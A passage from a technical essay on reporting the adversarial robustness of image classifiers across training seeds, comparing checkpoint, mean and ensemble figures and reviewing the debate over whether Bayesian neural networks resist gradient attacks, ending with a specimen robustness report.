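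The classification also changes when training ends, because the seed's effect is then a fixed property of the weights. If one of Le and Cao's MNIST networks were certified on 5,400 of 10,000 inputs instead of 54 of 100, its checkpoint interval would shrink from 44–64% to 53–55%, but no amount of testing would narrow the next-run interval that much.

Fixing the seed in advance makes this distinction less clear. If the software and hardware are fully deterministic, the seed already determines the result, and the evaluator is uncertain only because nobody has run the calculation. Full determinism is hard to achieve in practice, as Chang and colleagues found when repeated language-model runs with the same seed gave different models. For planning purposes, an evaluator can treat an untried seed as a random one.

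### Sets of priors instead of one

Somebody has to choose the prior, whether it covers network weights or pass rates. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that one probability distribution can't fully express ignorance. Their example is drawing the ace of spades from a deck that may have missing or duplicate cards. The usual probability of 1/52 assumes a standard deck, and quoting it for an unchecked deck hides that assumption.

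Their proposed remedy includes credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, apply the idea to neural networks in four steps:

1. Choose a few priors and a few likelihoods that seem defensible.
2. Compute a posterior for each combination, using variational inference.
3. Treat every weighted mixture of those posteriors as possible too.
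4. For a new input, report the lowest and highest probabilities that the set allows.

The same approach works for retrained models, where the calculation is much simpler. Suppose that a loan explanation holds for ten out of ten retrained models, and the bank requires a posterior probability of 95% that it would hold for more than 80% of them. The Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 96.8%, so the explanation passes, while the uniform prior gives 91.4%, so it fails. With a credal set made up of both priors and their mixtures, the bank would report "between 91 and 97%" and could see that the decision depends on the prior. After 20 successes out of 20, both probabilities exceed 99%, and the choice between these priors no longer matters. (These figures are not from either paper.)

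This example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that someone still has to choose the set of priors. If the set included priors that put almost all their weight on a low pass rate, the lower probability would stay near zero even after 20 successes. But a narrow set can leave out a prior that would have changed the decision.

Some objections to ordinary Bayesian methods are also weaker than they appear. Results from uniform priors depend on the choice of scale, but results from Jeffreys priors do not, although Manchingal and colleagues say they do. They accept that a hierarchical model, which puts a prior on the prior, could address some of their concerns, but object that it takes too much computation when there are many parameters. A run distribution like the one fitted to Le and Cao's networks has only two parameters, so this objection matters little there. Caprio and colleagues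 also reject hierarchical models on philosophical grounds.

Both papers report better results than competing methods, but both were written by advocates of credal sets, and the results concern predictions rather than the robustness of retrained networks. A credal set built by variational inference can also be too narrow if the approximate posteriors in it are too narrow.

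## One checkpoint, an average of scores or an ensemble: which figure to report

Someone with several networks, whether retrained or sampled from a posterior, can test each one and average the scores, or combine the networks' predictions and test the combination. The first method estimates μ, the average robustness of single networks, and the second estimates r(m_ens), the robustness of an ensemble. The two figures can differ greatly because the attacker targets each network separately in the first test and their combined prediction in the second.

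### One perturbation for all networks or one for each

Let ℓ(m, x′) be the loss of network m at a perturbed input x′, and let B be the set of perturbed inputs that the attacker may use. A network's loss at any particular x′ can't exceed its own worst loss over B:

ℓ(m, x′) ≤ max over z in B of ℓ(m, z).

Averaging both sides over networks preserves the inequality. The right side doesn't depend on x′, so the inequality also holds for whichever x′ makes the left side largest:

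max over x′ in B of E_m[ℓ(m, x′)] ≤ E_m[max over x′ in B of ℓ(m, x′)].

On the left, the attacker must use one perturbation against all the networks, while on the right the attacker may choose a different one for each, which can only help. The two sides are equal if a single perturbation is the worst one for every network.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the right side is one minus the average score at this input. The left side is the failure rate of a system that picks a network at random for each query, after the attacker has chosen a perturbation. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such a system a randomised ensemble. This term is easily confused with "ensemble robustness", which Zahavy, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning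 Algorithms*, use for an average of each network's own worst case. They estimated this average from five networks at a time but never combined the networks' predictions, so it belongs on the right side of the inequality.

The score of a conventional ensemble, which averages predictions or takes a vote, matches neither a single checkpoint's score nor the average of the checkpoints' scores. *Evaluating model ensembles*, an online note on scoring Bayesian models, compares averaging scores with averaging predictions when the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If two networks give the right class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their log losses average 1.20, but the log loss of their average prediction, 0.5, is 0.69. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged prediction never has a higher log loss than its members have on average. Robustness has no such guarantee,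 because it only counts whether each answer is right.

### Three networks and one vote

Suppose three networks all classify an image correctly. Each can be fooled by some perturbation, but no perturbation fools more than one of them. Their average robustness score on that image is zero, but a majority vote is robust because at least two networks always give the right answer.

At another image, one network is robust and a single perturbation fools both of the others. The average score is one third, but the vote fails. The table also includes a case in which one network is robust and different perturbations fool the other two.

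| Perturbations that fool the networks | Average score | One network picked at random | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different one for each of the three | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| One that fools two networks, none for the third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A different one for each of two networks, none for the third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same average score but opposite votes, so no formula can convert one figure into the other. The average score does set a lower limit. The vote can fail at an image only if at least two of the three networks are not robust there, so the average score at such an image is at most one third. If v is the share of images on which the vote is robust, the average score over all images is at most v + (1 − v)/3. Three networks that average 54.3%, like Le and Cao's MNIST networks, could therefore have a vote that is robust on anything from 31% to 100%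 of images. (This assumes that the networks agree on the unperturbed digits, as networks with 99.4% accuracy nearly always do.)

By the same argument, if a verifier has certified two of three networks at an image and both predict the same class, the vote is certified there too, so the verifier can skip the third network.

Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes can make an ensemble less robust than any of its members, because the averaged answer can change even when no member's answer does. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that picking a network at random is never less robust than always using the least robust member, but ensembles that average the networks' raw scores don't have this guarantee.

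An ensemble gains less the more often its members share a weakness. Dbouk and Shanbhag measured the gain for networks that differed in their random starting weights and were trained adversarially, meaning on images that an attack had already perturbed. On CIFAR-10, one small network withstood attack on 42.0% of images. Picking at random from five such networks raised this to 45.8%. According to their theorem, five equally robust networks could reach 88.4% if no perturbation fooled more than one of them. Different starting weights provided about 4 of a possible 46 percentage points. This comparison is not in the paper, and it assumes the other four networks were about as robust as the first. Most perturbations that fool one of these networks probably fool the others.

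Random choice also protects less if the attacker can try again. In the first row of the table, a perturbed image succeeds with probability one third. If the system draws a new network for each query, an attacker who submits the same image five times has an 87% chance of at least one success.

### Attacks on Bayesian averages

For Bayesian neural networks, the practical question is usually decision robustness, the robustness of the averaged prediction. Some researchers have claimed that this averaging is itself a defence. The most developed argument is by Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, and it has three steps:

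1. Real images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A network with zero loss everywhere on this surface has no slope along it, so an attack that follows the gradient can only push an image off the surface.
2. The training data don't determine the slope off the surface. For any infinitely wide network that fits the data perfectly, another fits equally well and has the opposite slope.
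3. In the weight posterior, these opposite slopes balance. If ∇⊥ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface, then E_w[∇⊥ f(x, w)] = 0 at every point x on the surface.

The average gradient then gives an attacker no direction to follow, even though each sampled network may be easy to fool. In experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Bortolussi and colleagues found that Bayesian networks withstood several attacks better than ordinary networks. Among networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the more accurate ones also tended to be more robust, whereas more accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust.

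In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. They examined the code for two earlier versions of this work (2020 and 2022) and found three errors that weakened the attacks.

The code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when it should have taken the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose, for example, that a perturbation has already fooled one of ten networks. Lowering that network's probability for the right class from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 0.46 but lowers the averaged probability by only 0.001. An attack on the average loss can therefore keep targeting networks that it has already fooled.

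The code also applied the softmax function twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so the predictions look much more even than they are and the attack gets a poor signal. Finally, some raw scores were so large that the computer rounded the gradients to zero, so the attack could not move and the networks looked robust. Feng and colleagues scaled the scores down while searching for perturbations, then tested the perturbations on the original networks.

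The published accuracy for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST was 97.0% under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss while staying within the radius. With the errors corrected and a radius of 0.3, accuracy was 2.2%. For variational inference, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

Feng and colleagues also trained new networks, and the table gives the networks' accuracy under projected gradient descent. They used a small convolutional network for the first two datasets and a larger one for CIFAR-10.

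| Method | MNIST, radius 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 0.1 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.6% | 6.7% | not tested |
| Variational inference | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| One ordinary network | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

Guessing at random would give 10%. At these radii, Bayesian averaging provided no useful protection.

### Why the theory and the attacks disagree

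A successful attack is conclusive, but another attack might succeed where this one failed, so 2.2% is an upper bound on those networks' accuracy under attack at that radius, whatever the theory predicts. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, and both results can be right because its conditions don't hold for the networks they attacked.

The proof requires infinitely wide networks, the exact posterior and data that lie on a flat surface. Real networks have finite width, and researchers can only approximate their posteriors. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge these limits, though they expect some of the protection to remain when the conditions hold approximately. The average gradient did shrink in their experiments as they added posterior samples. But even a small gradient can indicate how to change the input for an attack, and some attacks use only the gradient's sign.

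Even if every condition holds, a zero gradient does not guarantee robustness. The theorem concerns the gradient at points on the surface, while an attacker may use any point within the radius. To take an example that is in neither paper, suppose that moving a distance t off the surface changes the averaged score to 1 − 100t², and that the class changes when the score falls below zero. The gradient is zero at t = 0, but the class changes once t exceeds 0.1. An attack that starts from a random point near the image would find a nonzero gradient to follow. Bortolussi and colleagues accordingly claim a guarantee only against gradient-based attacks. They also tried an attack called ZOO, which needs no access to gradients, and found it less effective on Bayesian networks. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes in the output, so a flat average would hinder it too.

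The radii differ too. In their main comparison of attacks, Bortolussi and colleagues used radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST, well below those in the table. This probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Feng and colleagues found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks at smaller radii either. Their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks had only about 100,000 weights, and they leave open the possibility that larger ones behave differently.

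The theorem offers even less support for ensembles of retrained networks. It requires networks with opposite slopes to have equal weight in the posterior, and nothing ensures that an optimiser finds both kinds equally often. Bortolussi and colleagues expect bootstrapping the training data to be an ineffective defence, because it makes the networks vary along the surface of the data rather than away from it.

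Feng and colleagues recommend several checks for anyone testing an average of networks. The attack should target the loss of the averaged prediction, with dropout and any other random parts switched on, and the evaluator should confirm that the gradients are not zero. A simple way to test the attack is to increase the radius. If the ensemble still appears robust to very large changes, the attack probably isn't working. They also recommend attacking a few of the sampled networks separately.

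Some systems also refuse to answer when the networks disagree, so the refusal rule needs testing too. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain predictions first, and averaged accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. On this measure, rejecting images at random would score 50% and a perfect detector 87.5%. Their two-stage attack, PGD+, first changes the predicted class and then lowers the uncertainty. On MNIST it reduced the scores of three approximate methods to between 18% and 27%, so the networks assigned lower uncertainty to attacked images than to clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still scored 60%, so the paper's conclusion that every method failed is too strong in that case.

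Later work supports the general concern. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that perturbations could make a variational network uncertain about ordinary digits. They could also make it more certain about images of letters it had never been trained to recognise, though this was harder. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks against simulated attacks and includes PGD+ among its tests, which is sounder than relying on averaging alone.

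### Which figure suits which use

The right figure depends on what somebody will do with it. The table gives an example of each use for classifiers like Le and Cao's MNIST networks at a radius of 0.007. It again assumes that training a network takes an hour and verifying one input takes two minutes. (These designs and costs are not from any of the papers.)

| Use | Figure to report | Example design | Compute | Result |
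|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying one fixed network | Checkpoint interval | 1 network, 1,000 inputs | 34 hours | Within about 3 points |
| Comparing training methods | Mean interval | 34 networks, 8 inputs each | 43 hours per method | Within about 11 points |
| Retraining later | Next-run interval or a low quantile | 59 networks, 100 inputs each | 256 hours | A score that at least 95% of future runs should match or exceed, with 95% confidence |
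| Deploying an ensemble of five | Checkpoint interval for the ensemble | 5 networks, 1,000 inputs for the ensemble | More than 38 hours | Within about 3 points |

Someone deploying one fixed network needs the credible interval for that checkpoint and can use almost all the available compute on test inputs. An average over other seeds could mislead users because it describes networks they won't use. The average might be 54%, for example, when the deployed network is certified on only 20% of inputs.

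A researcher who claims that one training method beats another needs the interval for the mean score, or preferably for the difference between the two methods' means. The mean can hide occasional bad runs, so the researcher should also report the standard deviation or the individual scores.

An organisation that will retrain needs to know how the next network may turn out. A two-sided next-run interval is suitable if unusually good runs also matter. If only bad runs matter, a low quantile is more direct, such as the 5% quantile, which 95% of runs exceed. Estimating it without assuming a shape for the run distribution takes many networks, which is why the example needs 59. Assuming a shape would reduce the number, but the estimate would then depend heavily on the part of the distribution with the fewest runs.

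An organisation that can test each new network before release can reject a bad one and train another, so it mainly needs to know how many training runs to plan for. Under the run distribution fitted earlier to Le and Cao's MNIST results, a network has about a 24% chance of being certified on more than 80% of inputs. Getting one such network would take about four runs on average, and ten runs would produce at least one with probability 94%. The released network still needs to be tested on fresh inputs, because selection inflates its original score.

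Anyone who deploys an ensemble has to test it as a whole, with the same rule for combining predictions that users will encounter. Attacks designed for single networks may be too weak. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, calls an attack inconsistent if it can miss a perturbation that exists when every member classifies the original input correctly. Such an attack makes the ensemble look more robust than it is. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) shows that proving a set of classifiers robust against randomised attacks is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. The 38 hours in the table are therefore a minimum, since they assume that verifying five networks together takes no longer than verifying one.

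Ensembles also require more computation. In one comparison by Dbouk and Shanbhag, a conventional ensemble of four small networks withstood attack on 46.3% of CIFAR-10 images and used four times as much computation per prediction as a single network. Choosing at random among four networks trained for that purpose reached 46.4% with the computation of one network.

If the organisation will rebuild the ensemble later, one set of five networks is a single draw from the distribution of possible ensembles. Ten trained networks make only two ensembles with no members in common, so a next-run interval requires far more training for ensembles than for single networks.

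### The case for reporting only the shipped checkpoint

The strongest argument for ignoring other seeds is that users and attackers will encounter only one network. Once its weights are fixed, other seeds can't make it safer or more dangerous. Time spent training networks that nobody will deploy could instead go into stronger attacks, longer verification or more test inputs for the deployed one. The checkpoint interval also needs the fewest assumptions. It doesn't depend on the shape of the run distribution, and with 1,000 inputs, the choice between common priors hardly affects it. For the largest language models, it may be the only interval that the developer can support with data.

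This argument seems right for deciding whether to release a particular network. Other training runs can narrow the interval when networks from the same procedure are very similar, as Le and Cao's Mars networks were at most of the radii, but testing more inputs usually narrows it with less compute.

The argument no longer applies once the developer changes the weights. If the developer fine-tunes the network every month, last month's interval doesn't cover this month's checkpoint. The interval also doesn't support a claim that the training method is robust, or that someone else who follows the same recipe will get a similar network. A developer who has trained only one network can still publish its checkpoint interval if they state that they did one run and make no claim about others.

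### A specimen report

In the invented example below, a developer trains ten digit classifiers and ships one. The report gives the interval for the shipped checkpoint first because that is the figure users need, then uses the other nine runs to describe the training procedure. For an ensemble, the developer would include the rule for combining predictions in the target and record in the attack entry that the attack used the combined prediction.

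| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Target | Certified robustness of the shipped checkpoint, for digits from the same source as the test set |
| Runs | Ten, differing only in seed and all trained for the same number of epochs, with none discarded |
| Selection rule | The network with the most certified digits out of 100 selection digits; the ten counts were 8, 21, 30, 43, 52, 60, 68, 77, 88 and 91 |
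| Inputs | 1,000 other digits, drawn at random and not used for training or selection |
| Threat | Any change of at most 0.007 to each pixel |
| Attack and verifier | Projected gradient descent with 40 steps and five random starts, then α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per digit |
| Results | 880 proofs, 45 counterexamples and 75 timeouts |
| Prior | Uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Checkpoint interval | 86 to 90%, with 95% probability |
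| Effect of timeouts | If every timeout were a robust digit, the interval would be 94 to 97% |
| Mean interval for the procedure | 34 to 74%, from the t formula applied to the ten selection counts; it omits the error from sharing 100 digits |
| Next run | An 82% chance of a count between 8 and 91 on the same selection digits, assuming exchangeable runs |
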